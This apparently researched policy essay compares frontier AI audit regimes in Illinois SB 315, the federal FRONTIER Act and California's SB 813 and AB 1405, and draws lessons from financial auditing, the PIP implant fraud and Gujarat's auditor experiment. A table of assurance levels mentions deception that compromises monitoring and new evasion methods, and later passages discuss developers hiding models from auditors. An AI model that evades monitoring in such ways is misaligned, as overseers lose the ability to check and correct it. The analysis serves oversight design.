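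Legislators settled most of this format in about a week. CNHI, a newspaper group, reported that the bill's sponsors announced it on 13 May and that the Senate passed it on 21 May. Amendments between those dates clarified who could audit, what the audit should include and how to protect confidential information. The state agency, Senate Republicans, the advocacy group Secure AI and Anthropic, which the law will cover, contributed suggestions. The version the Senate sent to the House (the engrossed bill on the Illinois General Assembly website) has the same section 10(d) as the enacted law.

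### Keeping a promise and making a good one

One hypothetical developer promises in its framework to test every new model's biological laboratory skills and to hold back any model that scores above 40% until outside experts have checked the safeguards. Another promises to "consider biological risks and seek outside advice where appropriate". Both release a model that scores 45%, and neither consults an outside expert.

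The first developer's auditor must report a material deviation, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. The second developer's auditor may well find nothing wrong, although the two models are equally dangerous. Developers therefore have a reason to write frameworks like the second developer's. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that several companies' frameworks already contain commitments too vague to audit, such as a statement that the company "may also solicit external expert input".

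Section 10 uses the word "adequacy" only in requiring the framework to describe how the developer reviews the adequacy of its own safeguards before deploying a model. The auditor checks that this review took place. The auditor's recommendations also concern the company's processes for ensuring compliance, not whether its safeguards work.

A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The first developer could apparently raise its threshold from 40% to 50% on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the new framework three weeks later. The auditor would check that the company had published a justification on time, but section 10 doesn't require the justification to be good. Bad publicity might deter a company from doing this.

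The ban on misleading statements gives an auditor one way to examine the substance of a company's claims. If a company has announced that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, an auditor checking compliance with the ban has to ask what evidence supports that claim. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that was merely mistaken would often not be in violation. Even with this exemption, an ambitious auditor could use the ban to examine a great deal.

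NYU Stern defends the audit's modest scope on the grounds that experts still disagree about safety benchmarks. That is fair, and financial auditors have a similar limit. They report whether a company's accounts follow accounting rules, not whether the company is a good investment. But a frontier developer writes most of the framework its auditor will judge it against, whereas a company doesn't write its own accounting rules.

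An audit of "compliance" can be much more demanding if the law imposes stricter duties on developers. Illinois closely follows the audit clause in California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, including the assessment of whether senior staff are "empowered". But SB 1047 would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so to judge compliance, auditors would have had to consider whether the safeguards were adequate.

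An early version of SB 53, California's second attempt in 2025, would have delayed audits until 2030, and the final law requires none. According to NYU Stern, New York's RAISE Act also began with an audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after months of heavy influence from industry. Illinois brought back the audit requirement but left out the duty that would have made it most demanding.

### A federal bill with two examinations

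The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (H.R. 9925), would separate compliance from adequacy. It would require an annual compliance audit of large developers. Very large developers would also need a continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO), an outside body with a federal licence.

| | Illinois, section 10(d) | FRONTIER Act, section 4(c) | FRONTIER Act, section 5 |
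| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main question | Has the developer complied with section 10, including its own framework? | Has the developer complied with its own framework? | Are its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards good enough? |
| Access | Materials | Materials, records, personnel and systems | Materials, records, personnel and systems, on request |
| Restrictions by the developer | Security protocols | Security protocols | Reasonable and "narrowly tailored" protocols; the report must describe any material limits |
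| Reports | Annual | Annual | At least every six months |
| Government access to the full report | No clear right | Unclear | Yes |

Much of section 4(c) repeats the Illinois clause, but the bill improves on it by adding an explicit right of access to personnel and systems and by letting a new Under Secretary of Commerce set minimum requirements for frameworks. A federal rule could make the second developer replace "where appropriate" with something an auditor can check, which no Illinois agency has the power to do. The bill is inconsistent about whether the Under Secretary would see the full compliance report. One clause gives the Under Secretary access only to a redacted version, while another requires developers to send an unredacted copy of anything they redact before publishing.

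Under section 5, the IVO would assess whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

An invented example shows how hard that definition is to apply. Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $50 billion and could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If the probability of the catastrophe is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but at 6% the expected loss is $60 billion and it fails. The bill doesn't require this multiplication, but it is the obvious way to compare benefits and risks. Nobody can yet estimate such a probability well enough to tell 1% from 6%. The definition also puts no upper limit on the risk, so a sufficiently profitable or useful model could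 pass despite a sizeable chance of mass death. The bill has an outside IVO assess adequacy, but two competent IVOs could easily disagree about the same model.

The procedure is much better drafted. The IVO sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to soften the official version. The developer has 14 days to describe its response to any recommended corrections, and the IVO then has 7 days to give its opinion on whether the response is adequate. If the IVO later determines that a favourable finding no longer holds, for example because a model has gained new abilities, it must file a supplemental report within a week. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time.

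A developer that withheld access or failed to respond could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. But section 5 expressly requires the developer only to describe what it has done or intends to do about the corrections, not to carry them out, although later regulations could go further. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. For inadequate safeguards that don't pose such a risk, the bill relies largely on publicity and on rules the Under Secretary has yet to write.

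Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI has endorsed it (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). In September, the bill-tracking site LegiScan listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (*US HB9925*, 2026). As of 17 September, none of the AI bills approved by House committees had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

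The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit duties on frontier developers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 315 among the laws the bill targets. If Congress passed the bill before 2028, there might never be an audit in Illinois under section 10(d).

### How much the auditor would see

None of these clauses specifies how deeply the auditor must look. The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose differ mainly in how much time and access the auditor gets. The costs below are their rough estimates.

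| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with the option to switch off safety filters; some documents and interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Several months | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; decision records; interviews across departments | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
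| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and safety communications; authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In the paper's sample conclusions, an AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of queries turned up no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor might report having reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its rules for releasing the model.

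The Illinois Act calls for the kind of conclusion reached at AAL-2, because the auditor must establish whether the company implemented its framework and complied with it. But the Act clearly guarantees the auditor access only to "materials". An audit could consist of reading the framework, test reports and meeting minutes in a locked room, with less access to the model than at AAL-1. The auditor might then find a missing document, but would struggle to detect a carelessly run test or a safety review that managers had approved without reading.

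The legislature could have required a stated level of assurance and listed in an annex the minimum access an auditor needs to provide it, much as EU product law defines its conformity-assessment modules. Cost is a weak reason not to, because a $1 million audit would come to 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers.

Illinois does better on breadth. Its framework must cover all of a developer's frontier models, including their internal use, as well as the security of the weights. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which an accurate audit of one model can mislead people about the company:

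- The company may run a riskier model elsewhere, such as an internal research system with wider permissions than the public product.
- The audited model may behave differently after the company gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter, even if its weights stay the same.
- A model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat may still cause harm as part of a system that strings together many smaller steps.
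- The company may protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without any safeguards.

Theft is more than a theoretical worry, since the paper counts at least two frontier companies that have lost AI research secrets to thieves.

Even an audit of the whole company can miss a model that the company hasn't disclosed. At higher assurance levels, auditors would compare the company's computing records with its known training runs, and a large unexplained gap could reveal a hidden run. At lower levels, the paper expects auditors to take most claims about computing power on trust. Illinois auditors can ask for these records as "reasonably necessary" materials, but the Act doesn't mention them.

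### Auditing before there are standards

The technology industry's main objection to SB 315 was that nobody could perform the audit. *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), from the trade association NetChoice, argued that frontier safety audits had no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods, so companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk penalties of up to $3 million. TechNet, another industry group, objected to private firms making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, CNHI reported. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, had complained that nothing in the original bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. The final Act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of working with experts in frontier model safety.

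The objection confuses standards for conducting an audit with standards for a safe model. Accountants already have a general standard for conducting audits of this kind. ISAE 3000 is an international standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial accounts, and it can apply to an organisation's compliance with its own policies. There is no accepted standard for how safe a frontier model must be, but an Illinois auditor doesn't need one to check whether a company ran a test it had promised to run.

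NetChoice also asked whether a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would count as "unreasonable", but neither the Act nor the engrossed bill contains the ban on "unreasonable catastrophic risk" that it was criticising. It would be a good question about section 5 of the FRONTIER Act, under which the IVO must decide how much risk is acceptable.

The objection is stronger when applied to the frameworks, because ISAE 3000 requires suitable criteria, which must, among other things, be reliable enough for different practitioners to judge consistently. A promise to seek advice "where appropriate" may not qualify, and a careful auditor would then have to exclude it from the conclusion or explain why it couldn't be tested. The companies can solve much of this problem by writing clearer commitments, though the penalty for breaking a framework gives them a reason not to.

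Jeremy Kudon, who leads a coalition of AI start-ups, told legislators that audits would be an expensive burden for firms with few or no lawyers. That is hard to take seriously as an objection to the present law, which has a revenue threshold of $500 million. OpenAI and Anthropic, which will have to pay for audits, both supported the bill. They may have done so partly because audits would give them an advantage over competitors with smaller safety teams, but their support also suggests that they expect to find an auditor.

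NYU Stern answers the objection that standards are missing by arguing that the mandate will prompt their development, and that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare. The history of American financial auditing gives this argument some support, but standards took more than a decade to follow the mandate. Federal securities laws of 1933 and 1934 made audits a general requirement for companies selling shares to the public, and the accounting profession didn't adopt its "generally accepted auditing standards" until the late 1940s. In between, audits could still omit basic checks. Investigators discovered that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had reported nearly $20 million in assets that didn't exist. Its auditors had not physically checked the stock, because accepted practice didn't require it. Frontier AI auditors also lack the established profession that accountants already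 had in 1933.

In New York City, employers found auditors for their hiring software, but some of those auditors filled in missing data with random numbers. A mandate to audit frontier developers will probably likewise lead firms to offer audits by 2028, but the early audits may be poor while the methods improve.

CCIA's *Veto Request Illinois SB 315* (2026), a letter from another technology trade association, proposed studying the matter first. It cited Virginia, where the legislature has told a state department to examine, among other things, whether objective measures of AI risk exist and whether the state could license verification organisations. Such a study would be useful, but it may find few qualified auditors only because no law yet requires anyone to hire them. Illinois could have ordered a study and kept the 2028 date.

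Instead, it required auditors to follow accepted standards without making anyone responsible for writing them. NYU Stern suggests that the state's emergency management agency could issue non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit.

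## Who may audit, and who sets the auditing standards

A legislature can decide who may perform AI audits even if it can't describe a good audit. States regulate surgery in much the same way, mostly by licensing surgeons rather than prescribing how they operate. In September 2026 California passed two laws of this kind, SB 813 and AB 1405, and the FRONTIER Act would create a stricter federal version. All three leave most of the method to the auditor, so they work only if a public authority can tell good auditors from bad ones.

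### California's designated assessors

SB 813 would originally have created a seven-member state commission to write two tiers of standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing. The lower tier would have covered compliance with state law, and the upper tier would have covered systems that went well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for all of healthcare, finance and critical infrastructure. The legislature dropped both the commission and the duty to write standards.

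The version Governor Newsom signed on 9 September, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has a state agency approve the assessors instead. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs. It must at least consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable metrics, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and is independent of the companies it assesses.

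Each applicant must also tell the agency which benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use, so the legislature does not have to choose a test. An IVO reports to the agency and the legislature each year on its methods and any changes to its application.

Somebody at the agency has to judge the proposals, which is difficult. One applicant might offer to test a model's biological knowledge with 200 multiple-choice questions. Another might spend a month watching novices attempt laboratory tasks with the model's help, which would be far more expensive and informative. The Act doesn't oblige the agency to reject the first applicant, and developers would have an obvious reason to hire it. The agency must convene advisory working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the companies being assessed will help shape the criteria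 for their assessors.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. These must address failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, inadequate documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. The list doesn't include approving a dangerous model, though a bad enough mistake might count as evidence of incompetence.

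No developer has to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme voluntary and flexible. Some developers may want an IVO anyway, because Illinois will require frontier audits from the day California's criteria are due, and the auditor must have "demonstrated competence". A California designation would be a convenient way to prove that competence, although the Illinois law doesn't mention the designation.

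An audit could also help a developer in court. If a patient sues over a diagnostic system that missed a tumour, the developer can show the jury that the system passed an audit. Under SB 813, an audit performed to a standard "identified under this chapter" is relevant but not conclusive. The jury could still find the developer negligent, perhaps because the auditor never tested the feature that failed. As introduced in 2025, the bill would have given certified developers a defence against some of these claims. Dropping that defence was wise, because nobody yet knows how good the assessors will be.

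The court rule has a drafting problem, though. Legislators added it when the bill still included a commission that would publish standards. The agency now only has to identify and consider standards written by others while writing its criteria for IVOs, so a judge may have to decide which of those standards count.

### A register of auditors

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day as SB 813 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state. The enacted text defines a covered AI audit as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law (CalMatters, 2026, *AB 1405*).

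Registration mostly takes a fee and some paperwork. The auditor lists its certifications, describes its services in up to 500 words, and submits an operating procedure that names the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about its accuracy. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement, but it doesn't have to check that the procedure works. Someone like the next-door neighbour who worried the Illinois Senate's Republican leader could probably register, but couldn't lawfully do an audit without a competent team.

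The rules that apply after registration are better. An auditor can't assess a system it helped to design or operate. It also can't assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. The people doing the audit can't negotiate for a job with the client while it is under way. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025) preserves a March 2026 version that would also have barred them from joining the client for 12 months afterwards. The enacted law has no such ban, so an auditor could apply for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends.

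AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to describe anything within the audit's scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any material gaps in evidence or access. This is more useful than the Illinois requirement to describe the methodology and the nature of the information reviewed, because readers learn what the audit left out. But the report goes to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

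Registered auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards" to the extent that appropriate ones are available. Some may exist for bias audits, but there may be very few for audits of frontier developers, in which case the clause would require almost nothing about how those audits are done.

If licensed accountants comply with their own professional standards, the law deems them to satisfy its rules on independence and competence, and their reports need only address the required subject matter. Complaints against them go to the California Board of Accountancy. This arrangement makes sense for conflicts of interest, which accountants have regulated for decades, but less for technical competence, since an accountancy board is poorly placed to judge whether someone tested a language model properly.

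### A licence the IVO can lose

Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, a very large developer would have to hire a licensed IVO, so the licence would matter far more than a Californian designation. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. An applicant would submit a plan covering its methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would prescribe and check corrective action, and who would do the work. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of its plan is adequate.

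| | SB 813 | AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act, section 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | Enacted | Enacted | Pending bill |
| What approval allows | Use of the IVO designation | Selling or conducting covered AI audits | Assessing very large developers |
| What the authority judges first | Expertise and independence, under criteria it has yet to write | Little; the auditor supplies information | Independence and the adequacy of the whole plan |
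| Who proposes the method | The applicant | The auditor, following recognised standards where available | The applicant, subject to federal minimum requirements |
| Losing approval for a wrong verdict | Not expressly | Not expressly | Yes, with a defence |

Under the provision in the last row, the Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to have achieved acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and that the developer had failed to make them. Other grounds for revocation include a misleading plan, a failure to follow the plan, a loss of independence, and technological change that makes the IVO's methods obsolete. An IVO that followed its plan could therefore still lose its licence if it didn't keep its tests up to date.

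Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, welcomed the bill because it doesn't fix a single testing method in statute. Competing IVOs could improve their methods, and the government could remove those that did poor work. The power to remove IVOs is also supposed to offset a developer's temptation to pick an undemanding one.

It will do so only if somebody notices the bad work. Suppose a careless IVO approves ten models, each with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. If the chances are independent, the probability of no catastrophe is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so the IVO would probably finish the year with a clean record. A regulator learns too little from years without a catastrophe, so it has to check the work itself. The bill would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, but it doesn't specify how often.

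Lawsuits would put little pressure on IVOs to be careful. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless the plaintiff showed by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. Few firms would take the work without some protection, because liability for a single catastrophe could bankrupt them. But with immunity this broad, the main penalty for carelessness would be losing the licence.

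### How accountants got their standards, and then an inspector

In American financial auditing, the profession first wrote its own standards, and a public body later inspected the work. After the McKesson & Robbins scandal, the accountants' professional institute told its members in 1939 to observe stock counts and to confirm with customers what they owed. In 1941 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began requiring auditors to state whether they had followed "generally accepted auditing standards", although nobody had yet written such standards down.

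An institute committee produced a draft in 1947, and the members approved it the following year. The standards, ten in their final form, were short. An auditor had to be properly trained, have an independent mental attitude, exercise due care, plan the work, and gather enough competent evidence to support an opinion. Auditors used their professional judgement to decide how many invoices to check. The standards could be this general because auditors already had accounting rules to judge companies against and a licensed profession to fill in the detail, both of which AI auditors lack.

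The profession also policed itself, and by the 1990s the large firms were reviewing one another's quality controls. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a favourable review around December 2001, when Enron, one of Andersen's biggest clients, went bankrupt. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. In June 2002 another Andersen client, WorldCom, admitted to misreporting $3.8 billion of expenses.

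Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the next month. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation under the SEC's supervision, to register audit firms, set standards for audits of public companies, inspect the firms and punish violations. The board adopted the profession's existing standards as interim rules in 2003 and has replaced many of them since. A levy, mostly on public companies, funds the board. The Act also banned auditors from selling most consulting services to audit clients, and it made a committee of the client's directors, rather than its managers, responsible for hiring the auditor.

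AB 1405 copies the register, which was probably the least important of these reforms. California's agency may investigate complaints, but the law does not provide for regular inspections, and a client that has just received a favourable report is unlikely to complain.

### What the inspectors find

The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they have at least 100 public-company clients, and at least once every three years if they have fewer. Inspectors select some of a firm's audits and examine the evidence behind each opinion. The most serious findings, known as Part I.A, mean the auditor signed the opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. As the PCAOB's *Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) explains, such a finding doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong.

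For the four largest firms, the share of inspected audits with such a finding has swung widely:

| Inspection year | Big Four audits with a Part I.A finding |
| --- | --- |
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

The figures up to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025). Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026) gives the latest figure, along with rates of 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton, the next two firms. Brokerage-firm audits did worse, with inspectors finding faults in 66% of those they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

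More than 80 years after auditors began certifying that they had followed accepted standards, about one in three inspected audits at two national firms lacked adequate evidence. The PCAOB tends to inspect riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Still, written standards and a licensed profession don't guarantee good work, and without inspections the public wouldn't know how often audits fall short.

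The fall to 8% is harder to interpret. EY's rate dropped from 28% to under 5% in a year, and the firm called it its best inspection ever, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, suggests that the inspectors may have become more lenient. It estimates the odds of such a drop for the Big Four happening by chance at 1 in 14,000, and notes that the SEC has cut the board's budget and replaced nearly all its members. Audit firms can also challenge findings privately before a report comes out.

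The post acknowledges that this is speculation, and its trend line starts in 2022, near the worst point. A rate of 8% looks less extraordinary against the 12% of 2020. The post also criticized the PCAOB for not explaining the improvement. The following month, a staff report described better audit quality across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). However, international regulators recorded a slight rise in audits with findings in 2025 (Accounting Today, *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*). American enforcement has also weakened. *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, with penalties halved to about $17.6 million.

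Outsiders can't settle the matter, because the law keeps the firms' objections and the draft findings confidential. Criticisms of a firm's quality controls also stay secret unless the firm fails to address them within 12 months, according to PCAOB's *KPMG LLP* (2026). Secrecy probably makes firms more willing to cooperate, but it means the public has to trust the inspector. An AI regulator with similar powers would face the same suspicion whenever its verdicts became more favorable after a change of government.

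### An approved assessor that missed the fraud

European medical-device law also relied on approved assessors, known as notified bodies, and one of them certified a fraudulent manufacturer for years. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. Around 300,000 women worldwide received its implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved PIP's quality system and visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming, and its staff hid the industrial silicone beforehand. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported that unusually many implants were rupturing.

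Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown the company wasn't using the approved gel. In *Schmitt* (C-219/15, 2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the devices or examine the maker's business records. The body had to take all necessary steps only once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The Court left compensation to national law, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year.

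A Paris appeal court was harsher in 2021 and found TÜV Rheinland negligent, so it is still debatable whether the company did everything the law required. But on the Court of Justice's reading, an assessor could fulfil its ordinary duties without looking at the invoices that would have exposed the fraud. TÜV Rheinland had the state's approval and followed a recognised procedure, but the procedure depended on the manufacturer being honest.

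The EU responded by tightening how assessors are approved and how they audit. In 2013, teams from the Commission and other member states began helping to vet notified bodies for medical devices. The 2017 Medical Devices Regulation requires unannounced audits at least once every five years, with checks on product samples. Annex VII of the AI Act doesn't require unannounced audits.

A frontier developer could hide a model from its auditor much as PIP hid its silicone. The developer's computing records could reveal the model, as PIP's invoices could have revealed the silicone. Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires an auditor to check those records against the company's known training runs. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed IVO would do so only if its plan or a federal rule called for it.

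### Who should pay the auditor

PIP and Enron each paid their own auditors, TÜV Rheinland and Andersen. SB 813 and AB 1405 also let the client pay the auditor. SB 813 forbids making payment depend on the result, but auditors still know that a client may not rehire them if it fails the audit.

Andersen's experience with Enron casts doubt on the usual defence of client payment, which is that reputation keeps auditors honest because a firm with hundreds of clients would be foolish to risk its name for one of them. The $52 million Enron paid was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the partners who dealt with Enron had much more at stake in the account than the firm did.

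*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a direct test of the problem in Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state. Since 1996 the state had required polluting factories to hire environmental auditors. It already used many of the safeguards legislators tend to propose: it approved the auditors, limited how many factories each could take and how many years in a row it could audit the same one, and could strike off those who reported falsely. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

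The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 factories, and randomly placed about half of them under a new system for two years. The new system changed several things at once:

- The regulator's scheme assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid them a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
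- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one. This is strong evidence that the incentives were at fault, rather than a few dishonest firms that a stricter register would have kept out.

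A rough calculation shows why the reforms worked. Let *f* be the future fees an auditor would lose by failing a client, *p* the chance that someone exposes a false report, and *L* the auditor's loss if that happens. An auditor who cares only about money will lie when:

f > p × L

If an honest report would cost an AI auditor $3 million in future fees, and being caught lying would cost it a licence worth $20 million, lying is profitable unless the chance of being caught is at least 15%. Assigning auditors at random brings the lost fees close to zero, because the client can't choose whether to rehire the auditor. Repeating the measurements raises the chance of catching a false report. Licensing laws mainly increase what an auditor loses if caught, which does little good if nobody checks its reports.

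The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. Its findings also don't fully apply to AI. An engineer who repeats a chimney measurement can expect a similar reading, but a second evaluator of a model may get a different score by using better prompts or tools. There are few qualified frontier AI auditors to assign at random, and some may lack the expertise for a particular developer's systems.

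Paying auditors from a central fund is more practical. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that Anthropic, which would be subject to such audits, has proposed government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. The case for central funding is stronger in AI than in accounting, because an IVO might have only two or three possible clients, and losing one would severely cut its income. The FRONTIER Act would instead require conflict-of-interest and funding-disclosure rules, plus a yearly report from the Government Accountability Office on the market for IVOs and their independence from the industry.

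Big Four deficiency rates in PCAOB inspections have fallen since 2023 while clients went on paying their auditors, which offers some support for keeping client payment if someone inspects the work. But that depends on the inspector staying strict. Gujarat changed how environmental auditors were paid at the same time as it changed how their work was checked, and in 2015 its regulator made random assignment of these auditors the rule.

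## Coverage triggers: compute, revenue and spending

An audit law first has to identify which developers must hire an auditor. Illinois covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The EU sets a lower compute threshold and has no revenue test, while the FRONTIER Act would add a test of how much the developer spends on AI.

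### Counting the operations

A language model learns from text split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. With N parameters and D training tokens, total training compute is therefore roughly:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

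Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) on 16.7 trillion tokens (1.67 × 10^13) takes about 10^25 FLOP (6 × 10^11 × 1.67 × 10^13), which is the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

The formula multiplies a model's size by the amount of training data, so a small model can use more compute than a larger one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an unnamed model with 3.8 billion parameters that took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Another has 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because it was trained on 11 times as much text.

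A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time in seconds, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Using the Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip (989 trillion operations a second, at 50% utilisation), 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days. Renting them at an assumed $2 per chip-hour would cost about $11 million, and reaching 10^26 FLOP would cost about $112 million. The thresholds are set in total operations, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, describes the unit as operations per second, which measures a chip's speed.

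The 6ND shortcut suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Using the total number of parameters in the calculation would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly put the model well above the threshold.

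The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. A developer could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that used 1.04 × 10^25. Frontier training runs have grown several-fold a year, so an error of this size matters only for models close to the threshold.

Deciding which operations to count is harder. The Commission includes fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. It need not count safety tests, failed experiments or the training of separate reward models, which score a model's answers during training. These choices are reasonable, but they show that measuring compute is less straightforward than it first appears.

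### Europe's thresholds

| Source | Trigger | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU guidelines | More than 10^23 FLOP, and the model generates language, or images or video from text | Indicates a general-purpose AI model |
| EU guidelines | A modification using more than a third of the original training compute | Indicates that the modifier has become a provider |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk |
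| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | At least 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Presumption of high market impact, one factor in designating a model |
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 10^26 FLOP | Duties for frontier developers |
| California, New York and Illinois | The same, plus annual revenue above $500 million | Heavier duties for large frontier developers |
| FRONTIER Act bill | 10^26 FLOP, plus revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | Annual compliance audit |
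| FRONTIER Act bill | 10^26 FLOP, plus revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months | Assessment by a licensed IVO as well |

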